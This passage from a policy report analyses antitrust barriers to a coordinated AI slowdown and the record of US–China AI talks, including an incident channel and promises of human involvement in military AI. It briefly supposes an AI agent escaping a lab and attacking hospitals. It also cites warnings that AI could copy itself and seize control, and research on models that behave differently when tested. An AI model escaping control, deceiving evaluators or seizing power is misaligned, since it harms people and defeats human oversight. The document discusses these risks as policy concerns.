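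The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason, and limits damages to actual losses if the companies notify the antitrust agencies. But it excludes agreements that restrict the supply of products, and most agreements that restrict the partners' other research. Felstead suggests that Congress amend the Act to allow pauses in response to specific dangers, through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process.

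Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the president organize voluntary agreements between companies for national defence. The attorney general must find that no approach less harmful to competition would work, officials must attend the meetings, and an agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. These agreements have usually aimed to produce or deliver more of something, so using one to slow an industry down would go beyond their usual purpose, but the president could try it without a new statute.

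Congress could also pass a new exemption. Felstead favours a draft by the Law Reform Institute, based on a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyber threats. The draft covers exchanges of "information or assistance" about risks from frontier models, so it would protect Amodei's safety conversations but probably not an agreement to slow down. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill even before Amodei's essay.

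The Trump administration has been hostile to the idea. Three days after the essay, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He was giving his personal opinion, according to *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026), and he worried that the regulations would keep new competitors out. The administration later described the companies' request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Ferguson may be more open to guidance, since he voted against withdrawing the old guidelines.

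The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow or coordinate new AI capabilities should count as ordinary safety cooperation or receive special protection. *AI & Antitrust* (2026) gives their answers without attribution. Most also opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance, and several suggested business review letters or something similar. One warned that industries have long set anti-competitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought the leading developers had already shown they lacked the right incentives, and wanted direct regulation instead. At least one was willing to consider an exemption for explicit coordination.

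One respondent cited the engineers' case to argue that agencies may never trade competition for safety, but still preferred guidance to an exemption because agencies can update guidance more easily than Congress can amend a law. Companies most need help with agreements to slow down, but guidance would be least useful there because it can't overrule the Supreme Court.

Congress could avoid this difficulty by passing a law that requires developers to stop at a certain threshold. A company that stopped would then be obeying the law rather than conspiring with its rivals. Companies could also lobby together for such a law without breaking antitrust law.

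### Europe and China

An American exemption would not bind other countries' regulators. The EU's ban on anti-competitive agreements covers those that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. EU law exempts agreements that promote technical or economic progress, if consumers get a fair share of the benefits and the companies restrict competition no more than necessary. A pact to slow down would qualify only if the companies could show that safer development counts as such progress.

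China's Anti-Monopoly Law also prohibits competitors from agreeing to limit output or restrict the development of new technology. It exempts agreements that serve public interests such as environmental protection and disaster relief, and an AI safety agreement might qualify. The regulator would be unlikely to challenge an agreement that the Communist Party leadership wanted.

If governments wrote a global pact into their own laws, developers would mostly be safe from antitrust claims, because they would be doing what the law required. They might still have to prove that in court. In 2005, American buyers sued Chinese vitamin C makers for agreeing to limit exports and raise prices, and the makers answered that Chinese law had required them to. An American appeals court did not order the case dismissed until 2021. A pact that clearly specified each company's duties would make this defence easier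 to prove.

### Obstacle or excuse?

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". That's understandable, because any company could slow down by itself at any time, as *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) points out. Companies don't need a waiver to delay their own training runs, admit evaluators or publish safety research, so antitrust law is no excuse for not doing these things. The antitrust lawyer Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks they also have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

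But the law is an obstacle to an agreement on pace, particularly one with the inspections and penalties needed to overcome the prisoner's dilemma. Companies can discuss such an agreement and prepare for it, but they can't safely make it binding on each other without the government, even if they all sincerely support it. The companies therefore can't finish their part of Amodei's order of steps until there is at least some political will in Washington.

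Companies could show they are serious by giving the Justice Department a specific plan with defined tests, an independent auditor and an end date. If the department refused to clear it, they would have good evidence that antitrust law was the obstacle. A request for a broad exemption, which Law360 reports the companies have sought, is much easier to mistake for an attempt to escape competition.

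## What the United States and China have agreed so far

The US government could allow or order American developers to slow down together, but it needs the Chinese government to do the same for Chinese developers. The two governments have discussed AI since 2023, but nothing they have agreed to so far legally binds either of them or limits what a developer may build.

The agreements between the United States and China vary in how much they commit each government to do. A statement only expresses a shared view, and a channel is an agreed way of talking. In an understanding, each government makes a political promise about its own conduct. An obligation would bind both governments under international law.

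| Date | Occasion | Result | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Park summit | Declaration that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm | Statement |
| November 2023 | Biden and Xi near San Francisco | Agreement to hold government talks on AI | Channel, promised |
| March and July 2024 | UN General Assembly | Two resolutions, one led by each country | Statements |
| May 2024 | Officials in Geneva | One meeting, no joint text | Channel, used once |
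| November 2024 | Biden and Xi in Lima | Humans to control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Understanding |
| February 2025 | Paris summit | China signed the closing statement, the United States refused | None |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi in Beijing | Agreement to hold a government dialogue on AI | Channel, promised |
| September 2026 | Officials in New York | First AI session within the trade talks | Channel, used |
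| September 2026 | Trump and Xi in Washington | A continuing dialogue and an incident channel | Channels, promised |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | Humans to be involved in major military action | Understanding, on the American account |

The US and Chinese presidents have agreed three times in three years that their governments should talk about AI, but officials have publicly confirmed only two sessions, in Geneva and New York.

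### From Bletchley to Paris

The United States and China signed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023, along with 26 other countries and the European Union. It warned that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, whether intended or not. The signatories promised to study the risks and keep meeting. The next day, a smaller group of governments, including the United States but not China, backed a plan to test new models before release.

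Two weeks later, Biden and Xi met near San Francisco and agreed to start official talks on AI. Fudan University's analysts begin their history of government dialogue on AI with this agreement. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, now at Anthropic, helped lead the American side. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and didn't hold a second round before Biden left office.

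The United States and China found it easier to agree at the United Nations. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and in July it adopted a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build and use AI. Each government co-sponsored the other's resolution. But General Assembly resolutions are not binding, and both of these exclude military uses.

Biden and Xi made the most specific promise in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published it. The promise probably required little sacrifice, since neither government had shown any wish to let a machine launch missiles. It also left a large gap, because an AI system could still interpret the satellite and radar data behind a warning of attack, and a president could order a launch based on a false warning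 without breaking the promise.

By then the two countries were talking regularly again, in more than 20 dialogues on subjects from finance to defence. In the spring of 2023 they had had practically no working channels, and only their most senior officials were meeting, according to Pacific Forum (2024). Much of this progress depended on who was in office. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China and about 60 other signatories endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the new Trump administration refused to sign. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Nothing in the statement was enforceable, so the administration seems to have objected to common rules in principle and not only to the burden of following them.

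### Talks resume inside the trade negotiations

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days after he left, China's Foreign Ministry announced that the two countries' leaders had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The announcement did not include a date, an agenda or the rank of the officials who would take part.

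Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts of the summit and found that Washington emphasized deals, while Beijing emphasized a doctrine. Both used the phrase "strategic stability" but meant different things by it, which Liu calls a "mutually useful ambiguity". Such ambiguity can help when two leaders want a friendly visit, but it is a bad basis for a limit on AI, because either side could later be accused of breaking a rule it never thought it had accepted.

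By July, officials expected the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property to top the agenda for Xi's return visit. Suspicion also grew over the summer. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators claimed Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing the AI race. They pointed to the AI partnerships that China had just formed with 28 countries, mostly in the global South.

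The first session took place on 20 September, as part of trade talks at JPMorgan Chase's Manhattan headquarters. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng, who runs China's economic negotiations. A tariff truce due to expire on 10 November was at the top of the agenda, and the United States was also pressing for rare-earth magnets and other critical minerals, according to *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026).

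Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry called this the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. Officials had already met in Geneva, but through their diplomats and security advisers and under a different US president. The ministry said that the wider trade round had produced "multiple points of consensus" and named several on trade but none on AI. Bessent called the talks "very successful".

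### Two accounts of the Washington summit

Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September. American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the summit, but it ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, Institute for Security and Technology, 2026).

The White House then published its list of results as *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own as *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), in which AI is seventh of eight items. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the main passages of both lists.

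| Point | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |
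| What to call the technology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No such agreement; the text says "AI" throughout |
| Joint work against misuse | Not in the lines on the dialogue or the channel | Not in the list, but in the foreign minister's account |

The substance matches, so the dialogue and the channel are the best-documented results of the autumn. The promise to prevent misuse has weaker support. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that the leaders had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), but his ministry left this out of its list. The promise closely resembles what Xi had proposed in the meeting, so Wang may have described a Chinese proposal as a joint agreement.

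The disagreement over the name could complicate a treaty. Prokerala's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) explains that Trump thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. On 29 September he signed an order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which the White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Most people who want a treaty use "superintelligence" for something that doesn't exist yet, but the new American usage also covers existing systems, such as a chatbot that books restaurants. A treaty banning "superintelligence" would therefore need to define the term carefully, or Washington could read it as a ban on the whole AI industry.

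Some reports said that the leaders had also agreed on "minimum guardrails", but neither the Chinese list nor the American lines on the dialogue and the channel include them. Trump said during the summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). There is no good reason to count guardrails among the results unless one of the governments publishes a text that includes them.

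The leaders' speeches were friendly, but the lists had less substance. Xi told Trump that their countries should each develop their strengths instead of guarding against each other, and that humans must keep control of AI. According to a Chinese-language summary by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”* (2026), Trump replied that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking and cooperate more. Earlier that month, Trump had told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

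### What would set off an alert?

Suppose an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and began attacking Chinese hospitals. Chinese investigators would trace the attack to American servers and might mistake it for a US government operation. American officials could quickly send a message explaining that it was an accident, identifying the servers and describing how to shut the agent out. Beijing might not believe the explanation, since a government that had ordered the attack would also deny it. But Chinese engineers could check the technical details themselves, so those details would be useful even from a rival.

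Bessent has said that each side should be able to promptly warn the other of serious incidents involving its own models. Officials have not said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). They also haven't defined "serious", so Washington could reasonably have treated the July attack on Hugging Face, which developers in both countries use, as either a serious incident or a domestic break-in.

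The most detailed agenda came from the Chinese side. In early October the state-media account Yuyuan Tantian, republished as Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, reported that time had been very short in September and that negotiators planned to take up specific issues in November. It described three tasks:

- agree on how to classify risks, including what counts as a major one and what model behaviour amounts to a severe loss of control
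- decide which incidents each side must report, how soon, with what information, and what follows if it doesn't
- put AI governance into a broader framework of exchanges, with more countries taking part

The second task would make using the channel close to obligatory. Yuyuan Tantian argued that the mechanism had to be more than a verbal promise and that failures to report needed consequences. This goes well beyond either government's published text. A media account can't commit Beijing, but its report suggests that some people near the talks want rules as well as a way to contact each other. The report also quoted a California state senator, Jerry McNerney, who suggested that his state could start cooperating before Washington did.

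Even good rules would fail if the governments heard about incidents too late. An attack by AI agents could be over in hours, but California usually gives companies 15 days to report one. Companies would need to report incidents to their own governments much faster before a direct line between the two governments could be of much use.

Each side would also be tempted to stay silent, because a warning would reveal that one of its developers had lost control of a model, and perhaps what the model can do. American officials are unlikely to volunteer discoveries like the encryption flaws that Anthropic and OpenAI found this autumn, although such flaws matter to China too. The channel is best suited to reporting accidents that the other side would notice anyway.

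It isn't clear whether the November dialogue took place. On 8 October a reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, suggested asking the responsible Chinese department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*. On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would "advance" the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release. On 24 November, five days after the leaders met, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri still wrote in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) only that the next round was scheduled for November.

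By early December there was no public sign of a separate session. The governments may have met privately, or they may count the Shenzhen summit itself as the exchange. In September, the Yonhap news agency guessed that the American wording referred to that summit. If the summit was the exchange, the dialogue met its deadline but left most of its work undone, because two presidents would not classify model failures themselves.

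### Shenzhen and the promise about weapons

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Trump rejected global regulation, warning that it could hamper innovation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety and for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). Their positions had hardly changed since September. Xi's position is easier to maintain because "human control" commits China to nothing until someone defines it, whereas Trump was rejecting something fairly specific.

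The one new result emerged the next day, on television. Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and he counted this among the trip's major achievements. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of the promise from the same interview:

- humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes"
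- AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions"
- no major military operation should be launched "without a human being involved"

The first version covers every decision, including a single drone's choice of target. The other two cover only major actions, and the third seems to require only that a human approve the launch, whatever the machines do afterwards. An air-defence system that fires automatically at incoming missiles might violate the first version but comply with the third. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word used in the Lima statement, because an officer with ten seconds to approve a computer's recommendation is involved in the decision but has little control over it.

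Bessent's phrase "when it says that both sides agree" suggests that there is a written text, but neither government has published one. According to the Chinese accounts, Xi said that the two countries should keep AI under human control. That is compatible with what Bessent described, but it doesn't mention armies. So far, only the American side has reported this understanding, from memory and in three versions.

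There are other reasons for caution. At a conference in Spain in February 2026, both countries declined to sign a declaration on military AI, even though it was non-binding and one of its principles was human responsibility for AI weapons. Russia, which has the largest nuclear arsenal, is not a party to the Lima or the Shenzhen understanding. Its president was also in Shenzhen for the first three-way summit with Trump and Xi, according to NCUSCR's *Summarizing Shenzhen* (2026).

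If the promise is real, it still matters because it would extend the Lima principle from nuclear weapons to conventional war, and a president who has rejected most AI rules would have accepted it. Bessent said that competition would not affect the promise. He may be right, because neither general staff gains much by letting software start a war. For the same reason, the promise is only limited evidence about whether the two countries would agree to a slowdown, which would require each side to give up something it wants.

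### Hotline first, limits later?

Nuclear arms control also began with better communication. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, some messages between Washington and Moscow took many hours to arrive. The two governments signed the hotline agreement in June 1963. In 1971 they promised to notify each other immediately of any accident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. They first agreed to limit missiles in 1972. On this view, the incident channel is an ordinary first stage, and people who complain that it limits nothing are expecting limits too early.

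The United States and China have settled much less about their AI channel than the United States and the Soviet Union settled about the hotline. The hotline agreement specified the equipment, the cable route and the cities it would pass through, and the line was working ten weeks later. The same length of time after the Washington summit, there was no public sign that the AI channel was working or that anyone had been chosen to run it. Missile limits came nine years after the hotline, and a similar wait for AI limits would be too long if Amodei is right to fear a disaster within 6 to 12 months.

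James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis has taken part in negotiations with China. He said at a Brookings Institution event in October that arms control was not a suitable framework for AI at this stage, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). He argued that the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations need. He would aim for standards, principles and guidelines instead.

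Lewis is probably right about the present, but his objection is partly an argument for the talks, which are one way to get the data and narrow the disagreement about risk. At the same event, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested technical exchanges on testing for loss of control, building sandboxes that reliably contain a model, and assessing models that behave differently when they detect a test. None of this would require either side to slow down. Kyle Chan of Brookings would start with "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, some of it already public, and add to it over time. He also thinks the official status of the talks matters, because Chinese experts need approval from the top before they can engage seriously.

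Sheehan said two good outcomes for November would be a regular structured dialogue and a way to discuss fast-moving incidents that might cross borders. Chan thought both were feasible. These are modest goals, and by early December there was no public evidence that the governments had achieved either.

Dialogue can also become a substitute for limits. Leaders can get credit for acting responsibly by announcing talks at every summit while the AI race continues. This worry fits the record since 2023, in which presidents have repeatedly agreed to talks that produced little. Abiri argues in Caixin that an alert system starts to work only after something has gone wrong. He wants the governments to discuss next what a developer must do before it releases a powerful system. That discussion would test whether the two governments can agree on limits, because checks before a public launch are compulsory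 in China but voluntary in the United States.

The record so far looks slightly more like an early first stage toward binding commitments than a substitute for them. After two years with nothing, the two governments agreed to talk in 2026, and within about four months they had held a session and had a named channel. But everything they have agreed to leaves both of them free to race. In terms of the prisoner's dilemma, the talks may have made each side a little more confident about the other, but they haven't changed what either gains by racing.

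### AI at the trade table

The trade talks let the two countries discuss AI through officials who had authority and were already meeting. The September round was the eighth under this mechanism, and Bessent and He both report to their presidents. The talks have also continued despite tariffs above 100 percent. China would want something in return if it accepted a limit on its developers, and trade negotiators can offer lower tariffs or easier access to technology.

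The danger is that the two governments will use AI safety as leverage in trade talks. At the Washington summit, the leaders extended the tariff truce by only two months, to about 10 January. Its future depends largely on their next meeting, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If the truce collapses, either side could suspend the AI dialogue in retaliation, or offer to resume it in exchange for minerals or chips. Economic officials may also lack the expertise to judge a technical warning.

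Keeping AI out of the trade talks would not remove this risk, because China has also cut off talks over disputes about Taiwan rather than trade. It suspended several military channels in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited the island, and halted nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. Given that record, the trade channel may be the safest one available, because both governments lose money when it closes.

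There is little evidence yet that either side has used AI safety to bargain for concessions. The United States tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Xi met Trump anyway. Bessent said afterwards that the restrictions would stay, so China doesn't seem to have got any relief from them in return for talking. No one outside the two governments knows whether the new rule is connected to the silence about the November session.

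The two governments could run the incident channel separately from the dialogue. Limits on development need a bargain, and trade talks are a reasonable place to seek one. But a warning about an out-of-control model is most valuable during a dispute, which is also when a trade negotiator is most tempted to withhold it. The governments could assign the channel to technical agencies, staff it around the clock, and promise in writing to keep it open whatever happens to the trade truce.

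## What creates or blocks political will in Washington and Beijing

A limit on AI development would have to satisfy many people who will never take part in the negotiations, including senators, generals, industrial planners and voters. In *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described such negotiations as two-level games, in which each leader bargains with both foreign governments and domestic groups and needs a deal that both will accept.

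### How two-level games work

Putnam calls the set of deals that a country's domestic groups would accept its "win-set". Governments can agree only on a deal that lies in both win-sets, so larger win-sets make agreement more likely. He uses "ratification" for any domestic approval that a deal needs, even without a vote, so the theory can also apply to a one-party state. One of his examples is the Japanese military's role in approving a naval treaty in 1930.

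Domestic groups compare a deal with having no deal, not with their ideal deal. Those who expect uncontrolled AI to end in disaster may therefore accept inspectors and lost profits to prevent it, while those who think the danger is remote will reject nearly any deal that requires a sacrifice.

A negotiator can benefit from a small win-set, meaning that few deals would win approval at home. During the Panama Canal talks, the Americans repeatedly warned Panama that 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. This made it easier for them to refuse concessions. But if both leaders face such tight constraints, there may be no deal that both countries would accept.

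Putnam also distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a government cheats because it gains from it, from involuntary defection, in which a leader means to keep a promise but can't get it approved at home. The prisoner's dilemma leaves out involuntary defection, and inspectors and penalties do little to prevent it.

Disagreement within a country can make a deal easier to reach. Suppose that 45 percent of voters would accept only deal A, 45 percent would accept only deal B, and 10 percent would accept either. Each deal beats no deal by 55 to 45, so the negotiator can agree to either one. If instead 90 percent would accept only A and 10 percent would accept either, B loses to no deal by 90 to 10, and the negotiator can agree only to A.

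Putnam's main case is the Bonn economic summit of 1978, where West Germany promised to stimulate its economy, Japan promised faster growth, and the United States promised to free its oil prices. In each government, a powerful minority already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding but couldn't get it adopted on its own. American officials who want mandatory AI testing could similarly argue that China will accept limits only if the United States does, and Chinese regulators could make the same argument about the United States. But foreign pressure only works this way if some people in both governments already want limits.

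### What Americans fear and what decides their votes

Most Americans are worried about the speed of AI development, according to an AP-NORC Center poll summarized in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that this concern crosses party lines and that 67 percent disapprove of Trump's handling of AI. A Politico poll reported in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) covered extinction and falling behind. *AP Voter Poll* (PBS News, 2026) lists the leading answers to the AP Voter Poll's election-day question about the country's most important issue.

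| Poll | Question, in paraphrase | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| AP-NORC, September | How important is it that the government keeps AI under human control? | About 8 in 10 say extremely or very important |
| AP-NORC, September | How important is it that the government competes with China on AI? | A little under half say extremely or very important |
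| Politico, September | Is there a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity? | 63% yes |
| Politico, September | Is it acceptable to slow down, and perhaps fall behind, to reduce that risk? | Split |
| AP Voter Poll, November | What is the most important issue facing the country? | About 4 in 10 the economy, about 3 in 10 the state of democracy |

These results are compatible because people can rate human control of AI as extremely important without ranking it against other issues, and still vote on the price of groceries. The economy and democracy together made up about seven in ten answers in the AP Voter Poll, leaving three in ten for all other issues. A politician who ignores AI therefore risks less than the 64 percent figure suggests.

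Politico's question about falling behind is closer to the choice a president faces, and people are divided on it. Trump's voters in particular wanted to keep a lead over China. But the question describes a slowdown in which the United States might fall behind, which an agreement with China is supposed to prevent. Support might be much higher for a slowdown that China verifiably joined, though it might also be lower if voters didn't believe in the verification. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, which fits Amodei's pacing better than MIRI's halt.

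### What the November elections changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November and take control in January 2027. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, wrote the next morning that they might win 56 Senate seats and up to 261 House seats. He doesn't think AI decided votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. The technology writer Casey Newton attributed the result mainly to high prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption, with anger at the administration's support for big technology companies as another strong factor, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026).

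Data centres were the exception. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which large majorities of voters opposed building them in their own communities. Newton counted at least 38 jurisdictions that approved bans or restrictions. Hashim quotes a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria might affect about 45 percent of planned growth in American data-centre capacity.

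Someone can oppose a data centre because of electricity bills or noise and have no opinion on loss of control, so these votes are poor evidence of support for a treaty. They could still affect the bargaining, because if American voters are going to limit American computing anyway, a deal that also limits Chinese computing looks better than no deal. Developers may avoid the restrictions, though, by building in other states or abroad.

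The Republican Congress mostly promoted AI and declined to restrict it. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reports that Democrats plan many bills on AI systems and data centres. *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* (Bracy, 2026) explains that Democrats will also control the committees and their power to issue subpoenas. Subpoenas could matter more than the bills at first, because they don't need the president's signature and could reveal facts about AI incidents that companies have kept private. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) writes that the elections could lead to a federal standard and closer ties with Europe. Hashim predicts that a bill on frontier models will pass early in 2027 and that Trump might sign it.

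None of this gives Congress the power to negotiate with China, which remains with the president.

### Industry money and a divided Republican Party

AI companies and investors spent heavily on opposing sides before the elections, so a president has no single industry position to satisfy. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict AI regulation, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

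Newton concluded that the pro-AI committees and Elon Musk, who spent nearly half a billion dollars, got almost nothing in return. This is some evidence that money alone can't buy AI policy. But the elections were a bad test, because voters were punishing Republicans for other reasons. Money may also have more influence in a primary or on the details of a bill that few people read.

Republicans disagree about AI too. Trump opposes slowing development because he fears it would give China an advantage. Senator Josh Hawley has sponsored a bill to make developers submit advanced models for federal evaluation, and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill. The vote showed how little support the industry's favourite measure had once it became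 controversial, though most of the senators who voted to protect state laws were not endorsing a slowdown.

Putnam's example of deals A and B suggests how a president might use these divisions. Republicans who distrust China might accept a deal that put inspectors in Chinese data centres, while those who distrust technology companies might accept one that restrained American developers. A limit that applied to both countries and was checked by inspectors would offer something to both groups, but it would also anger people who oppose both foreign inspectors in California and new rules for business.

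### The votes an agreement would need

The size of the Democratic majority matters differently for each kind of commitment. The table uses Hashim's early figures of 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats, and assumes that every member votes and every Democrat agrees.

| Route | Votes needed | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 67 senators | 11 senators |
| Statute the president signs, against a filibuster | 60 senators and 218 representatives | 4 senators |
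| Statute passed over a veto | 67 senators and 290 representatives | 11 senators and 29 representatives |
| Executive agreement under existing powers | None | None |

A treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, so 34 senators could block one even after the Democrats' best result in decades. Putnam notes that this rule gives American negotiators a bargaining advantage but makes other countries warier of dealing with them. China would have good reason to worry that the United States would sign a treaty and then fail to ratify it, which Putnam calls involuntary defection. It would also have to consider that the next president could withdraw.

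Trump may be better placed than a Democrat to win over those eleven Republicans. According to the "Nixon to China" theory, named after Richard Nixon's opening to Beijing, the public trusts a deal with an adversary more if a hawk makes it. *The ratification premium* argues that dovish presidents can overcome this disadvantage by bargaining with other political leaders. In 2010, for example, Barack Obama promised more money for modernizing nuclear weapons while seeking Republican votes for the New START treaty. A future Democratic president might have to make a similar bargain, perhaps by pairing an AI treaty with more spending on military AI, which could weaken the restraint the treaty is meant to provide.

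### Who decides in Beijing

Xi Jinping and the other members of the Politburo Standing Committee make the main decisions, and party commissions coordinate ministries with different interests. The Cyberspace Administration polices what AI services show the public, the industry and planning ministries promote growth, and the Ministry of State Security looks for foreign threats. The army wants AI for its own purposes. If Xi wanted an agreement, the National People's Congress would almost certainly ratify it.

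China is therefore less likely than the United States to break a commitment because of domestic opposition. It may be more likely to break one deliberately, because it has no independent press, court or opposition party to expose a secret project. Xi also can't plausibly tell Trump that China's legislature limits what he can agree to.

Chinese leaders want both growth and safety, but they have set clearer targets for growth. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, called for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. It also called for stronger safeguards but set no numerical target for them. The State Council included a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but not for 2025. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi urged the country to become self-reliant in AI chips and software, and asked for systems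 to give early warning of AI risks and respond to emergencies.

Official Chinese texts openly discuss loss of control over AI. In its AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024, a national standards committee warned that AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself and try to seize control from people. A revised version a year later added preventing loss of control to its guiding principles. The framework is guidance, so a developer can ignore these passages without breaking a law.

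### Is China's concern sincere?

The best evidence that Chinese leaders are sincere about AI safety is what they tell their own officials. In early 2025, China added AI safety to its national emergency plan, which is unlikely to have been done to impress foreign diplomats. Because the Party seeks broad control, it also has an obvious reason to fear systems that no one controls. Chinese scientists share the concern. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, has joined Western researchers in calling for red lines against AI that copies or improves itself without human approval.

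There is also good evidence that Beijing uses safety tactically. At the UN Security Council on 24 November, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for responsible use of AI but warned against "overstretching the concept of national security" and "erecting technological barriers", as quoted in Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). He didn't name the United States, but American chip controls are the most obvious barrier. He also wanted technology to be governed mainly through the UN, where China has much more support than in a group of rich democracies.

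China published its global AI governance plan in Shanghai in July 2025, when Premier Li Qiang also proposed a world AI cooperation organization. A year later, 29 countries signed the founding agreement, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The members include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, and the headquarters will be in Shanghai. The organization's stated aim is to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", but that aim doesn't limit what members' companies may build. The organization gives Beijing a forum to offer technology and training to poorer countries and help write the standards they use.

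A government can fear losing control of AI and still want its rival to bear most of the burden of preventing it. China's approval rules for chatbots are weak evidence that it has this fear, because they also serve censorship. A concession, such as extending those rules to models that companies use only in-house or letting foreigners inspect a data centre, would be much better evidence than another speech.

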